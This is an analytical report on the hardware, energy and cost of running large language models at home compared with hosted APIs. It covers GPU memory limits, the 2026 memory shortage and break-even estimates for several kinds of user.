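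The PC with one card is slow because about 19.5 of the 21 GB per token must come through PCI Express at 64 GB per second. Keeping the parts that every token needs on the card reduces this traffic, and the PC's processor can run some experts from main memory. Processing prompt tokens together helps less than it would with a dense model in video memory, because thousands of tokens use practically every expert between them. If the software processes 8,000 tokens at a time, it has to move about 374 GB to the card 11 times. Few desktop PCs can hold 400 GB of main memory.

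Apple's Mac Studio with the M3 Ultra chip was available with 512 GB of memory, which it reads at 819 GB per second. This is less than half the RTX 5090's bandwidth, but the whole model fits in memory. The machine's main weakness is slow arithmetic, for which the table uses an assumed rate of 30 trillion operations per second, about a fourteenth of the RTX 5090's FP8 rate. A four-minute wait for a first answer is tolerable in a long session if the machine keeps the cache, since each later request adds only a little text, but much less tolerable for someone who opens many different documents.

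Machines with 128 GB of memory are too small for GLM 5.3 at four bits but suit middle-sized mixture-of-experts models such as gpt-oss-120b, which needs about 65 GB and uses about 5 billion parameters per token. NVIDIA's DGX Spark has 128 GB of memory and reads it at 273 GB per second, so it could generate at most about 100 tokens per second with gpt-oss-120b.

Actual speeds are lower in every case. Erdil assumes that an H100 sustains 75% of its listed bandwidth and 70% of its listed arithmetic speed. If the Mac sustained similar shares, it would generate about 29 tokens per second, still faster than most people read. But even its upper limit is below the slowest speed in the tests of GLM on datacentre chips, and the largest open models do not fit in its memory. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, does not fit on a server with eight B200 chips, according to Quilici and colleagues. Running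 it at home would take three of these Macs or about 50 RTX 5090 cards.

### Work that suits a consumer card

A consumer card does best with a model that fits entirely in its video memory. Qwen3.8 27B takes up 14.6 GB at four bits. An RTX 5090's full listed bandwidth would allow about 120 tokens per second, and 75% of it would allow about 90. These speeds are within the range that datacentres offer for much larger models.

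Speculative decoding can raise the speed further by using arithmetic capacity that would otherwise sit idle. A small model drafts several tokens, and the large model checks them all in one reading of its parameters. It keeps the draft up to the first token it rejects and replaces that one. The rule for accepting tokens ensures that the text has the same statistical distribution as if the large model had written it alone. If the large model accepts each token with probability *a* and the draft has *n* tokens, Erdil gives the average yield of each round as:

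**tokens per round = (1 − aⁿ) ÷ (1 − a)**

Erdil found acceptance rates of 70 to 90% for pairs of Llama models. At 80%, a draft of four tokens yields an average of 2.95 tokens per round. With a draft model a tenth the size of Qwen3.8 27B, each round would take about 11.4 milliseconds, and the limit would rise from about 120 to 260 tokens per second. The draft model would need another 1.5 GB of memory, plus room for its cache.

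Several people can also share a card, because recent models need little memory for each conversation. Qwen3.8 27B stores about 33 kilobytes per token, or 0.26 GB for 8,000 tokens. An RTX 5090 has about 15 GB left after loading the parameters and allowing for overhead, enough for up to 58 conversations of that length. The real number would be somewhat lower, because the layers without a growing cache also store a fixed amount of data for each user.

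| Load on one RTX 5090 | Limit for each user, tokens per second | Total |
|---|---|---|
| One conversation of 8,000 tokens | 121 | 121 |
| Eight conversations of 8,000 tokens | 107 | 860 |
| 58 conversations of 8,000 tokens | 60 | 3,500 |
| One agent with 88,000 tokens | 102 | 102 |
| Five agents with 88,000 tokens each | 62 | 310 |

A family or small office could therefore share one card with hardly any loss of speed. One person can also fill a batch by running several agents at once. Koparkar cites data from the model marketplace OpenRouter showing that agents use 15 times as many tokens as a simple chat. The agents' long histories take up more memory, though, and only about five would fit at the length in the table. A mixture-of-experts model would write faster for one user but gain less from the first few additional users, because different requests need different experts.

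Overnight jobs make the best use of a card because nobody is waiting for each answer. At 75% of the limit for 58 conversations, an RTX 5090 would write about 75 million tokens in eight hours, compared with 2.6 million for a single conversation. Jobs that are mostly reading, such as sorting or labelling documents, depend on arithmetic speed instead. At 70% of its FP8 rate, the card could read about 5,400 tokens per second, or more than 150 million in the same eight hours. Both estimates assume the software keeps the card busy throughout.

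### Energy per token at home and in a datacentre

Batching saves energy as well as money. The table gives energy per output token. The consumer card's figures are its 575-watt power limit divided by the speeds above. The Mac's power is about 170 watts, the average Saad-Falcon and colleagues measured when running a smaller model on a Mac Studio with 128 GB.

| Hardware and load | Model | Joules per output token |
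|---|---|---|
| RTX 5090, one user | Qwen3.8 27B | 4.8 |
| RTX 5090, 58 users | Qwen3.8 27B | 0.16 |
| Mac Studio, one user | GLM 5.3 | 4.4 |
| B300, 75 tokens per second for each user | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 7.7 |
| B300, 100 tokens per second for each user | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9.8 |

The B300 rows use measured speeds and about 1.9 kilowatts per chip, a figure calculated from SemiAnalysis' results for GLM 5.3, which list 9,932 tokens per second per chip and 5.2 million tokens per second per megawatt. The B300 rows also include the energy for reading eight prompt tokens per output token. The home rows leave out prompt reading and assume the highest possible speed. At 75% of that speed, an RTX 5090 serving one user would use about 6.4 joules per token, plus whatever the rest of the PC uses.

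A single user of a consumer card therefore uses nearly as much energy per token as a datacentre running DeepSeek V4 Pro, a model 59 times as large. That model uses only 49 billion parameters per token, though, so the work per token differs by less than a factor of two. The datacentre's advantage here is a much more capable model for similar energy.

Datacentre chips also waste energy when they serve only one user. TileRT generated 340 tokens per second for one user on eight B200 chips. If each chip drew 1 kilowatt, that would be about 24 joules per token. An RTX 5090 shared by 58 users would need only 0.16 joules per token, because sharing lets the card do almost 30 times as much work at the same power.

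## Whether manufacturers will supply consumer cards with enough memory

Better software gives home users a better model of the same size every few months, but the amount of video memory on a card depends on its manufacturer. In 2026, memory was so scarce that Nvidia had strong reasons to use it in products other than consumer cards.

### Memory on GeForce cards since 2020

The largest memory on any of Nvidia's GeForce gaming cards rose from 24 GB in September 2020 to 32 GB in January 2025, which is just under 7% a year. Over roughly the same period, the memory on datacentre chips rose from 80 GB to 288 GB.

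| Year | Largest GeForce card | Memory | Datacentre chip | Memory | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | RTX 3090 | 24 GB | A100 | 80 GB | 3.3 |
| 2022 | RTX 4090 | 24 GB | H100 | 80 GB | 3.3 |
| 2025 | RTX 5090 | 32 GB | Blackwell Ultra | 288 GB | 9 |
| 2026 | No new card | 32 GB | Rubin | 288 GB | 9 |

Datacentre memory therefore grew by about 30% a year between 2020 and 2025, or about 45% if measured from the first A100, which had 40 GB. Memory grew in jumps in both the datacentre and GeForce lines, so neither line's annual rate reliably predicts its next generation. If GeForce cards kept gaining 7% a year, the largest would have about 62 GB in early 2035. By Epoch AI's memory formula, that is enough for a four-bit model with about 98 billion parameters, about a tenth the size of the trillion-parameter models now in commercial use.

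A card's memory size follows from how the designer connects the memory chips:

**card memory = (bus width ÷ 32) × chips per connection × GB per chip**

The bus is the set of data lines between the GPU and its memory, and each memory connection uses 32 of those lines. A designer can put two chips on one connection by mounting them on both sides of the circuit board. The RTX 3090 has 12 connections with two 1 GB chips each. The RTX 5090 has 16 connections with one 2 GB chip each. A wider bus takes up more of the GPU's edge and uses more power, so the cheapest way to add memory to a card is to wait for memory makers to fit more on each chip.

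Memory makers now sell 3 GB GDDR7 chips. The table shows how much memory these chips could add to a consumer card and the largest four-bit model that would then fit, according to Epoch AI's formula.

| Card | With 2 GB chips | Largest model | With 3 GB chips | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5080 (8 chips) | 16 GB | 13 billion | 24 GB | 27 billion |
| RTX 5090 (16 chips) | 32 GB | 42 billion | 48 GB | 72 billion |

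Increasing the RTX 5080's memory from 16 GB to 24 GB would double the size of model that fits on it, because the cache and overhead stay the same. For example, Qwen3.8 27B, a current model, needs 14.6 GB for its parameters and about 2 GB for overhead, which is slightly too much for a 16 GB card but fits easily on a 24 GB one.

### How datacentre demand squeezed graphics memory

Samsung, SK hynix and Micron make most of the world's DRAM, which includes HBM, GDDR and the memory modules in servers and PCs. They can shift production between these types, so large orders for HBM and server memory leave less capacity for GDDR.

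Micron told investors in 2024 that a gigabyte of HBM3E takes about three times as much silicon as a gigabyte of DDR5, the memory in ordinary PCs. If the same ratio holds between HBM4 and GDDR7, the 288 GB of HBM4 on one Rubin GPU takes about as much silicon as the memory of 27 RTX 5090 cards.

TechSpot's *PC Partner warns entry-level GPU shortages will get worse* (2026) reports that DRAM prices rose several times during the year as datacentre demand grew. It adds that suppliers may favour larger or more profitable orders when memory is short, which limits how many cards manufacturers can build and raises their cost. *NVIDIA & AMD Graphics Card Prices See Massive Increase in China* (Mujtaba, 2026) reports that by July Chinese shops had begun to stockpile cards because they expected further price increases. Stockpiling worsens a shortage, but the shortage can end abruptly when shops sell their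 stock.

Like memory, TSMC's production capacity is scarce. TSMC makes the RTX 50 series GPUs and Nvidia's Blackwell datacentre chips on the same class of process, so Nvidia can use its share of that capacity for either.

### What Nvidia and a card maker have said

Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Fourth Quarter and Fiscal 2026 Results* (February 2026) said that supply constraints would be "a headwind to Gaming" in the following quarter and beyond. Chief financial officer Colette Kress told analysts that supply would be "very tight" for a couple of quarters, according to Reuters' *Nvidia expects gaming chips shortage to last until year-end* (2026).

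Nvidia's gaming revenue had just fallen 13% from the previous quarter, which the company attributed to retailers' inventories returning to normal after the holidays. Gaming revenue for the full year rose 41% to $16.0 billion, so Nvidia had not been depriving the business of resources before the shortage. Datacentre revenue was 12 times as large, at $193.7 billion.

In August, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that the "entire supply chain is challenged", according to Fortune (2026). Nvidia had forecast 70% revenue growth for its next fiscal year, and PC Gamer's *Nvidia says it would be making a whole lot more money* reports that Huang blamed a lack of memory for the forecast not being higher. While memory limits datacentre sales, Nvidia gives up some of those sales if it uses memory capacity for gaming cards.

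Investors can no longer tell whether or how far gaming sales have fallen. TweakTown notes that Nvidia now combines gaming with workstations, robotics and cars in a segment called Edge Computing, which the company says better reflects its sources of growth. Nvidia (2026) reported $7.2 billion for this segment in the quarter to July, 27% more than a year earlier. In the following quarter, datacentres brought in $107.6 billion of Nvidia's $115.8 billion in revenue, leaving $8.2 billion for everything else. Nvidia could still have sold fewer gaming cards, because prices rose and sales of the segment's other products may have grown.

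The accounts of PC Partner, which owns the card brands Zotac, Inno3D and Manli, show this effect. In the first half of 2026 it sold fewer cards than a year earlier, but its average price rose 10.7% and its revenue rose 1.5%. The drop in sales was about 8% if cards accounted for all of its revenue. Net profit more than doubled, to about $69.5 million. According to TechSpot, PC Partner expected worse shortages of entry-level cards in the second half of the year, along with higher prices and much longer waits for other components. *The rest of this year is going to suck even harder* (James, 2026) also stresses that memory is not the only constraint.

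### Reports from distributors and leakers

The most specific claims about supply come from unnamed people in the trade. On 25 November 2026, TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Cuts RTX 50-Series Supply as RTX 60-Series Faces Possible Delay* relayed a post on Board Channels, a Chinese forum for distributors. According to the post, Nvidia told card makers to expect 20 to 30% fewer gaming GPUs from November through January. The claim covers only China, although Nvidia has extended such cuts to other regions before. *Nvidia might be about to cut GPU supply in a major way* (Allan, 2026) reported the same rumour on the same day, but this is not independent confirmation.

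TechPowerUp also mentions a reported 15 to 20% cut in January 2026. If both reports are right and supply did not recover in between, card makers would now be getting 32 to 44% fewer GPUs than in late 2025. Some manufacturers have reportedly steered distributors towards the RTX 30 series, which dates from 2020, because RTX 50 stock had run out.

High memory prices seem to have affected larger cards most. In July, Morales (2026) reported in *Nvidia RTX 50 Super GPUs are reportedly ready, but stuck in limbo* that Nvidia had finished improved RTX 50 cards with 3 GB memory chips but was holding them back because each chip cost two to three times as much as a 2 GB one, or 1.3 to 2 times as much per gigabyte. TechSpot had already concluded in February, from Kress's warning, that the Super cards would not appear soon, if ever. A November rumour in TechRadar's *Nvidia RTX 5080 Super rumor suggests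 it's now delayed* also pointed to a delay. Nvidia has not announced these cards, so it has not broken a promise to release them.

The next full generation may also be late. TechPowerUp, citing Taiwan's *Commercial Times*, reports that Nvidia planned to start mass production of RTX 60 cards, based on the Rubin design, by the end of 2027 but may now miss that date. Earlier leaks pointed to 2028. The RTX 5090 would then remain the largest GeForce card for at least three years, compared with a little over two for each of its two predecessors.

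### Whether the shortage will pass

Booms in the memory business have often ended in gluts. DRAM prices soared in 2017 and 2018, manufacturers expanded, and prices collapsed in 2019. Another slump in 2022 and 2023 caused heavy losses. High prices are encouraging expansion again, and Micron said in December 2025 that its new factory in Idaho should produce its first wafers, the silicon discs from which chips are cut, in mid-2027. If the pattern repeats, GDDR7 will become cheap again before the end of the decade, and Nvidia could easily give the RTX 60 series 3 GB chips.

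So far, though, forecasts of a recovery have slipped. In February, Kress discussed what might happen if supply improved by the end of 2026. By September, she expected Nvidia's supply to fall short of demand at least through the fiscal year ending in early 2028, according to Manufacturing Dive. That forecast covers the whole company, and gaming cards are unlikely to recover before the more profitable datacentre chips. In November, Hively (2026) also called the outlook gloomy in *There Is No End In Sight For The GPU Supply Problem*.

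A more pessimistic explanation is that datacentre buyers will keep outbidding home users even after new factories open. They pay more per gigabyte. Epoch AI's price comparison implies roughly $40,000 for a GB300 chip with 288 GB, or about $140 per gigabyte, while the RTX 5090's launch price of $1,999 is about $62 per gigabyte. The gap is wider per piece of GPU silicon. A GB300 contains two large pieces, and each brings in about ten times as much as the one in an RTX 5090. These are prices for complete products, and the GB300's HBM costs more to make than the RTX 5090's GDDR, so the difference in profit per gigabyte is less certain than the difference per piece of GPU silicon.

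Nvidia's contracts suggest this preference could last for years. Its supply commitments were $95.2 billion in January 2026. They were $390 billion in November, according to *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026). Kress said the company's supply agreements run to the end of the decade, according to *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* (Kerravala, 2026). Memory makers have made similar choices. In December 2025, Micron announced it would close Crucial, its consumer memory brand, to serve larger customers in faster-growing markets.

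Long contracts could eventually increase the supply of memory for consumer cards, because they give memory makers the confidence to build factories that could later produce GDDR. Memory makers' preference for datacentre customers depends on datacentre demand growing as fast as memory production. As Nesov argued about training budgets, spending on AI cannot keep multiplying at its recent pace for many more years. If it levelled off around 2030, memory makers would have new factories and fewer buyers for HBM, which is how previous gluts began. Memory might then be cheap for home users in the early 2030s, even if Nvidia still preferred datacentre customers.

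TechRadar's *Is the GPU stock crisis down to real shortages* describes a report that Amazon was buying more racks of AI chips than it could install. The technology critic Ed Zitron concludes that Nvidia is pushing surplus chips onto datacentre customers at the expense of gaming cards. On Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), management said that its chips were "fully utilized across every cloud we serve", but this does not cover chips still waiting in warehouses. The *Commercial Times* reports waits of 26 to 40 weeks for new orders of B300 systems, which suggests real demand, though hoarding would also lengthen waits. If Zitron is right, supply could recover suddenly once large buyers worked through their stocks.

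### Product lines that Nvidia keeps apart

The RTX 5090 had only 32 GB when it appeared in January 2025, well before the shortage, so scarcity cannot explain the limit. Nvidia sells a workstation card, the RTX PRO 6000, that uses the same GPU design with 96 GB of GDDR7. It has 3 GB chips on both sides of the board and could hold a four-bit model of about 160 billion parameters. In 2025 it cost about $8,500, some $6,500 more than an RTX 5090. Buyers therefore paid about $100 for each of the extra 64 GB, when graphics memory itself sold for a few dollars per gigabyte.

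Nvidia has restricted its consumer cards in other ways too. It dropped the RTX 3090's NVLink connector from the RTX 4090, and since late 2017 its licence for GeForce drivers has prohibited most use in datacentres. A company that sells nearly the same chips at very different prices has to stop professional customers from buying the cheaper version. Limiting memory is an effective way to do this because large models need a lot of it and games mostly do not.

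The usual defence of smaller memory on GeForce cards is that gamers, their main customers, would be paying for memory they seldom use. The RTX PRO 6000's price also covers error-correcting memory, professional software support and a smaller production run. Competition should also limit any deliberate restriction of memory, but AMD put little pressure on Nvidia to add memory to GeForce cards in 2025, because its top gaming card that year had only 16 GB. AMD did launch a 32 GB workstation card in 2025, the Radeon AI Pro R9700, at $1,299, although its memory bandwidth is little more than a third of the RTX 5090's.

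Product separation best explains the slow growth in memory before 2026, while the shortage and Nvidia's preference for datacentre customers explain what has happened since. No public evidence shows that Nvidia created the shortage to push home users to hosted services. Cheaper memory would remove only one of the obstacles to larger consumer cards, so Nvidia could return to 3 GB chips and still stop at 48 GB to protect its workstation cards.

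### Desktop machines with large shared memory

People who want to run larger models at home can now buy a shared-memory machine, such as the Mac Studio, instead of waiting for a graphics card with more memory. These machines usually use LPDDR, a low-power memory developed for phones and laptops. They can hold far more memory than a graphics card, but with much lower bandwidth.

| Machine | Largest memory | Largest four-bit model | On sale |
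|---|---|---|---|
| PCs with AMD's Strix Halo chip | 128 GB | about 200 billion | Since 2025 |
| Nvidia DGX Spark | 128 GB | about 200 billion | Since October 2025 |
| Nvidia RTX Spark laptops | 128 GB | about 200 billion | Arriving in autumn 2026 |
| Apple Mac Studio (M3 Ultra) | 512 GB | about 900 billion | Since March 2025 |

The model sizes are based on Epoch AI's allowances for cache and overhead, with another 12 GB reserved for the operating system. The 512 GB Mac Studio was the version with the most memory, not the standard one.

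Ackerman (2026) reports in *The Era of Local AI May Finally Be Here* that PC hardware designed for running models locally is expensive but becoming widely available. Examples include the DGX Spark, AMD's Ryzen AI Halo desktop and the new RTX Spark laptops. The laptops cost up to $6,000. At that price, a laptop with 128 GB of memory costs about $47 per gigabyte for a complete computer, less than the RTX 5090's launch price per gigabyte for the card alone. Nvidia developed RTX Spark with Microsoft for Windows PCs and has adapted several open models, including Qwen 3.8, to run well on its home and office hardware.

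Nvidia evidently sees a market for local AI that does not depend on gaming cards. But shared-memory machines need DRAM too, and one with 128 GB needs four times as much as an RTX 5090. A lasting shortage would also raise their prices and limit their supply. TechPowerUp reports that waiting times for the DGX Station, Nvidia's much larger desk-side machine, already exceed those for some datacentre systems.

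### Flash memory and chips with a built-in model

Flash, the memory in phones and solid-state drives, stores far more data per chip than DRAM and could hold a model's parameters much more cheaply. Ordinary flash is too slow, so Sandisk is developing high-bandwidth flash, which stacks 16 chips beside the processor, much like HBM. Sandisk is aiming for 512 GB and 1.6 TB per second per stack in its first design. One stack could hold GLM 5.3, which takes 402 GB at four bits, but its bandwidth would limit the model to about 75 tokens per second.

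Flash takes longer than DRAM to deliver the first byte and wears out after many writes. Neither weakness matters much for parameters, because they don't change and the chip reads them in a largely predictable order. The cache changes with every token, so the chip would still need some DRAM for it. Sandisk planned to deliver samples in the second half of 2026 and expected customers to receive samples of the first devices for running AI models in early 2027. Datacentre companies are likely to get the first finished products.

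The start-up Taalas goes further and builds the model into the chip. The chip's transistors and wiring represent the parameters directly, so it does not need to fetch them from memory. In February 2026 Taalas presented a working chip with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B built in and quoted a speed of about 17,000 tokens per second for one user. That is over a hundred times the limit for a much larger model on an RTX 5090. Taalas offered the chip through an online demonstration and a hosted service, not as a product for home PCs.

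That chip covers more than 800 square millimetres for 8 billion parameters. At the same density, a model the size of Qwen3.8 27B would need three or four such chips, though a newer manufacturing process would help. The buyer also could not replace the model, which is a serious drawback while small models improve so much each year. Fixed chips would make more sense if that progress slowed, and they would avoid most of the need for DRAM.

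### How many people run models locally

Manufacturers will build more memory into home hardware only if enough people want it, and good figures on demand are scarce. The clearest come from Stack Overflow's 2025 developer survey, in which 51% of those who named the tools they used to build AI agents listed Ollama, a program for running open-weight models on one's own computer. About 31% of developers in the survey used agents. If the same people answered both questions, roughly one developer in six was using Ollama.

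That estimate does not show how often they used it or on what hardware, and many small models run on an ordinary laptop. Programmers are also far more likely than others to install such software. TweakTown notes that some buyers use gaming cards such as the RTX 5090 to run complex models, but Nvidia does not publish how many, and its new Edge Computing segment makes the number even harder to estimate.

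Ackerman says privacy is the main attraction of local AI for many users, because their data never leaves the machine. Ackerman also cites predictable costs and a free choice of model. Businesses share these reasons and can pay workstation prices. If businesses make up most of the demand for local AI, Nvidia could serve it profitably with RTX PRO cards and shared-memory machines, and give GeForce cards only as much memory as games require.

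## When owning hardware costs less than a hosted API

At late-2026 prices, an RTX 5090 saves money only for someone who uses it heavily or would otherwise pay for a much more capable hosted model. Graphics cards became far more expensive in 2026, while hosted models became cheaper. Studies that showed a card paying for itself within months used older prices and assumed heavy use.

### The break-even formula

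A buyer pays for the hardware once. Each day of use then saves what a hosted API (a service that charges by the token) would have cost, minus the cost of electricity:

**days to break even = hardware price ÷ (API cost avoided per day − electricity per day)**

A $2,000 card that saves $3 a day in API fees and uses 50 cents of electricity a day breaks even after 800 days. If the electricity costs as much as the API would, the card never breaks even.

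Idle time, resale value and labour change the result, so a fuller version is:

**days to break even = (hardware price + set-up labour − resale value) ÷ (API cost avoided per day − electricity in use and while idle − upkeep labour per day)**

An idle card saves nothing on API fees but still draws power. At 30 watts, it would use about $39 of electricity a year at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. An hour of upkeep a month, at $50 an hour, adds $600 a year, which is more than many people would spend on API tokens.

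Resale value can matter more than either. Someone who bought an RTX 5090 for $1,999 in January 2025 could have sold it at a large profit in November 2026. Someone who buys one now risks a large loss, because the card will lose most of its value if the memory shortage ends.

### Two studies that found payback within months

*A Cost-Benefit Analysis of On-Premise Large Language Model Deployment* (Pan, Chodnekar and colleagues, 2025) compares nine open-weight models running on a company's own GPUs with five hosted models. It estimates how many tokens each machine could produce in a month of business hours and what each hosted service would charge for the same number. The table shows four of the models.

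| Open model | Hardware | Tokens per month | Months to break even with Claude 4 Opus | Months to break even with GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EXAONE 4.0 32B | One RTX 5090, $2,000 | 127 million | 0.3 | 2.3 |
| Qwen3 30B | One RTX 5090, $2,000 | 114 million | 0.3 | 2.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Two A100s, $30,000 | 139 million | 3.9 | 30.9 |
| Kimi K2 | 16 A100s, $240,000 | 507 million | 8.7 | 69.3 |

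Pan and colleagues say they assumed eight hours of use a day for 20 days a month, but their token counts correspond to 22 days. This small discrepancy matters much less than their assumption that the hardware works at full capacity throughout those hours. EXAONE fits on the card with room for a cache only if it is stored at about four bits per parameter. At that precision, one conversation could reach at most about 104 tokens per second. Pan and colleagues assume 200 tokens per second, so at least two conversations would have to run at once throughout the working day.

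The study nevertheless recommends small models to businesses that use fewer than 10 million tokens a month and repeats the payback time of 0.3 to 3 months. At 10 million tokens a month, the same formula gives a payback time of 29 months for EXAONE compared with GPT-5. The study calls models like Kimi K2 economically attractive above 50 million tokens a month, but at that level the formula gives Kimi K2 a payback time of 59 years.

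Pan and colleagues also assume two output tokens for every input token, which raises the API bill because output costs eight times as much as input on GPT-5. With two input tokens for every output token, EXAONE's payback period rises from 2.3 to 3.9 months. Including the cost of staff and the rest of the computer, which they leave out, would lengthen it further.

*Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs* (Knoop and Holtmann, 2026) measured the speed and power use of four open models with 8 to 27 billion parameters. The tests covered 79 configurations on three kinds of RTX 50 card rented through an online marketplace. Running Qwen3-8B in NVFP4 format, one RTX 5090 generated a total of 411 tokens per second across eight simultaneous requests with 8,000-token prompts, and 4,678 across 64 requests with short prompts. At 12 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity for a million output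 tokens cost 3 cents with the long prompts and a fraction of a cent with the short ones.

They then calculated payback at 30 million tokens a day, half of them input and half output, using API prices from January 2026:

| Card and price | Days to break even with GPT-5 nano | With GPT-5 mini | With Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5060 Ti, $500 | 73 | 15 | 1 |
| RTX 5070 Ti, $900 | 132 | 27 | 2 |
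| RTX 5090, $2,000 | 292 | 59 | 4 |

At 1 million tokens a day, the RTX 5090 would need 8,772 days, or 24 years, to break even with GPT-5 nano. Thirty million tokens a day is a lot for a small business, since the output alone is about 11 million words. The paper's abstract gives a payback time of under four months at that volume, which is true of the cheapest card but not of an RTX 5090 compared with GPT-5 nano.

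Knoop and Holtmann also say that long prompts extend the payback time by a factor of 5 to 30, but their own formula gives a much smaller increase. With their electricity costs for long prompts, the RTX 5090 would take 333 days to pay back at 8,000 tokens per prompt and 741 days at 32,000, compared with 292 days for short prompts. The increase is smaller because electricity costs, which rise many times over, start as a tiny part of the calculation.

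### Choosing a fair hosted comparison

Both studies get their shortest payback times by comparing a small local model with an expensive hosted one. Pan and colleagues accepted any open model whose scores were within 20% of the best commercial models. EXAONE averages only 2.65 points below GPT-5 on their four benchmarks, but it trails by 11.5 points on GPQA Diamond and leads in programming. They give no prices for hosted versions of the open models, which would have been the fairest comparison.

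Knoop and Holtmann's comparison with GPT-5 nano is fairer than their comparison with Claude Opus 4.5. They describe GPT-5 nano as similar in ability to the models they ran, but they tested only how much accuracy each local model lost through compression and did not compare local models with hosted ones. Their four-day payback against Claude Opus 4.5 would apply only to a buyer who had been paying for a frontier model to do work that an 8-billion-parameter model could handle.

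If a model that fits on one card is good enough for a task, a cheap hosted model of similar ability is too. Owning the card therefore saves money only if it costs less than using that hosted model. OpenAI's Luna line is a suitable comparison for Qwen3.8 27B. Qwen3.8 27B matched GPT-5.6 Luna in August, but OpenAI has since replaced that model with GPT-6 Luna, which scores higher and costs less.

### Hardware and API prices in late 2026

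The RTX 5090's price rose to about 2.5 times its $1,999 launch price in under two years. One version cost $3,889.99 by early May 2026, according to a price scan in TweakTown's *It's official, high-end gamers*. By August, the card alone cost at least $4,800, more than some complete PCs containing it, according to Windows Central's *Standalone RTX 5090s now cost at least $4,800*. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's top-end RTX 5090 gaming GPU now costs at least $5,000* reported a minimum price of $5,000 by September.

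On 15 November, the retailer Newegg had 21 versions of the RTX 5090 in stock, starting at $6,599, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia RTX 5090 stock returns to Newegg with 21 models*. Buyers could no longer easily avoid that price by buying a complete PC. A week earlier, TechRadar's *Nvidia's RTX 5090 disappears from Lenovo and HP* had found no desktops with the card ready to buy from either company. Prices of cheaper cards rose too. TechSpot's *GPU Prices Are Spiraling Out of Control* (2026), which compares the lowest prices in ten countries, found that graphics cards had become 35% more expensive in three months.

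Machines with shared memory also became more expensive. Nvidia's DGX Spark cost $3,999 with 128 GB when it went on sale in October 2025. A year later, Nvidia introduced a version with half the memory, starting at $4,999 (Kampman, 2026, *Nvidia introduces 64GB DGX Spark to throw local AI fans a lifeline*). Voltgrid News' *A 128 GB AI Box Costs $3,499.99 on Strix Halo* (2026) compared prices for 128 GB machines on manufacturers' websites on 28 November. A small PC with AMD's Strix Halo chip cost $3,499.99 and Microsoft's RTX Spark desktop cost $5,999.99. The only one in stock with the DGX Spark's GB10 chip cost $7,901.

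Hosted models, by contrast, became cheaper. In September, OpenAI launched GPT-6 Luna and the mid-priced GPT-6 Sol at half the price of their predecessors or less (Franzen, *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models*, 2026). Sol's price stayed the same when version 6.2 followed in November (ModelIndex, *GPT-6.2 Sol API Pricing & Speed*, 2026).

Prices for frontier models fell by less, at 20%. Anthropic's *Claude Fable* gives the June price of Fable 5 as $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, and Franzen's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives the price of Fable 5.2 as $8 and $40. OpenAI made the same cut to its top model, from $10 and $50 for the September version (OpenRouter, *GPT-6 Astra*) to $8 and $40 for its successor (ModelIndex, *GPT-6.2 Astra API Pricing & Speed*, 2026). The cost of a finished task may have fallen further than these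 prices suggest, because both of OpenAI's new models need fewer output tokens for demanding work, according to its *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

The largest cut was for cached input, text the provider has already processed and can reuse. Anthropic charged $1.00 per million cached tokens for Fable 5 and $0.25 for Fable 5.1. For Fable 5.2 it charges $0.20, according to ModelIndex's *Claude Fable 5.2 API Pricing & Speed* (2026).

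| Item | Earlier price | Price in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| RTX 5090 | $1,999 (January 2025) | $6,599 |
| 128 GB machine with GB10 chip | $3,999 (October 2025) | $7,901 |
| 128 GB machine with Strix Halo chip | | $3,500 |
| GPT Luna, input / output | At least $0.20 / $1.00 (GPT-5.6) | $0.10 / $0.50 (GPT-6) |
| GPT Sol, input / output | At least $4 / $20 (GPT-5.6) | $2 / $10 (GPT-6.2) |
| Claude Fable, input / output | $10 / $50 (June 2026) | $8 / $40 |
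| Claude Fable, cached input | $1.00 (June 2026) | $0.20 |

Hosted open-weight models can also be cheap. Erdil modeled H100 servers and estimated that running a dense model with 70 billion parameters costs $0.27 per million output tokens. A hosted copy of Qwen3.8 27B should cost less than that to run, so a provider could profitably sell it for less than Luna's output price. SemiAnalysis tested GLM, a large open model, on coding sessions and found a running cost of about 2 cents per million tokens, most of them cached input. Both figures exclude the provider's profit.

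Flat subscription prices have changed less. The usual entry-level plan has cost $20 a month since 2023, and Anthropic launched its Max plans for heavy users in 2025 at $100 and $200 a month.

### Break-even for three kinds of user

The following cases use an RTX 5090 at $6,599 running Qwen3.8 27B, with electricity at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, the rate Pan and colleagues used. The costs exclude resale value, and the two individuals each already own a PC that can hold the card.

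- **The light user** asks 30 questions a day, each with 2,000 tokens of input and 2,000 of output, including the model's reasoning.
- **The coding-agent user** makes 800 requests a day. Each has 86,000 tokens of cached input, 2,000 of new input and 413 of output.
- **The small office** asks 2,000 questions about its documents each working day, with 8,192 tokens of input and 512 of output. It pays $8,000 for the card and a basic PC, leaves the machine on overnight and spends an hour a month on upkeep at $50 an hour.

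The coding-agent case combines two sources. *Two Meters* (paddo, 2026), a programmer's analysis of ten days of their own work with Anthropic's Claude Code, counted 8,002 requests to Fable 5. Cached input made up 67% of the cost of those requests at API prices. The request lengths come from the median in SemiAnalysis's coding tests, and the split between cached and new input is assumed. With these lengths and this split, cached input would be 68% of the cost at June prices, so the two sources agree closely.

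The table shows each user's daily API bill and how long the card would take to break even. Luna's price for cached input is assumed to be 5% of its normal input price, the same proportion as for Sol and Astra.

| User | GPT-6 Luna | GPT-6.2 Sol | Claude Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light user | $0.04; 900 years | $0.72; 26 years | $2.88; 6 years |
| Coding-agent user | $0.67; 34 years | $13.38; 16 months | $39.78; 5.5 months |
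| Small office | $2.15; never | $43; 9 months | $172; 2 months |

The Luna column comes closest to comparing models of equal strength, and there the card would not pay for itself within its useful life in any of the three cases. The office would never break even, because upkeep and electricity cost more than its Luna bill. Even if upkeep were free, breaking even would take 18 years. The other columns apply only if Qwen3.8 27B can replace a stronger model without extra retries or corrections.

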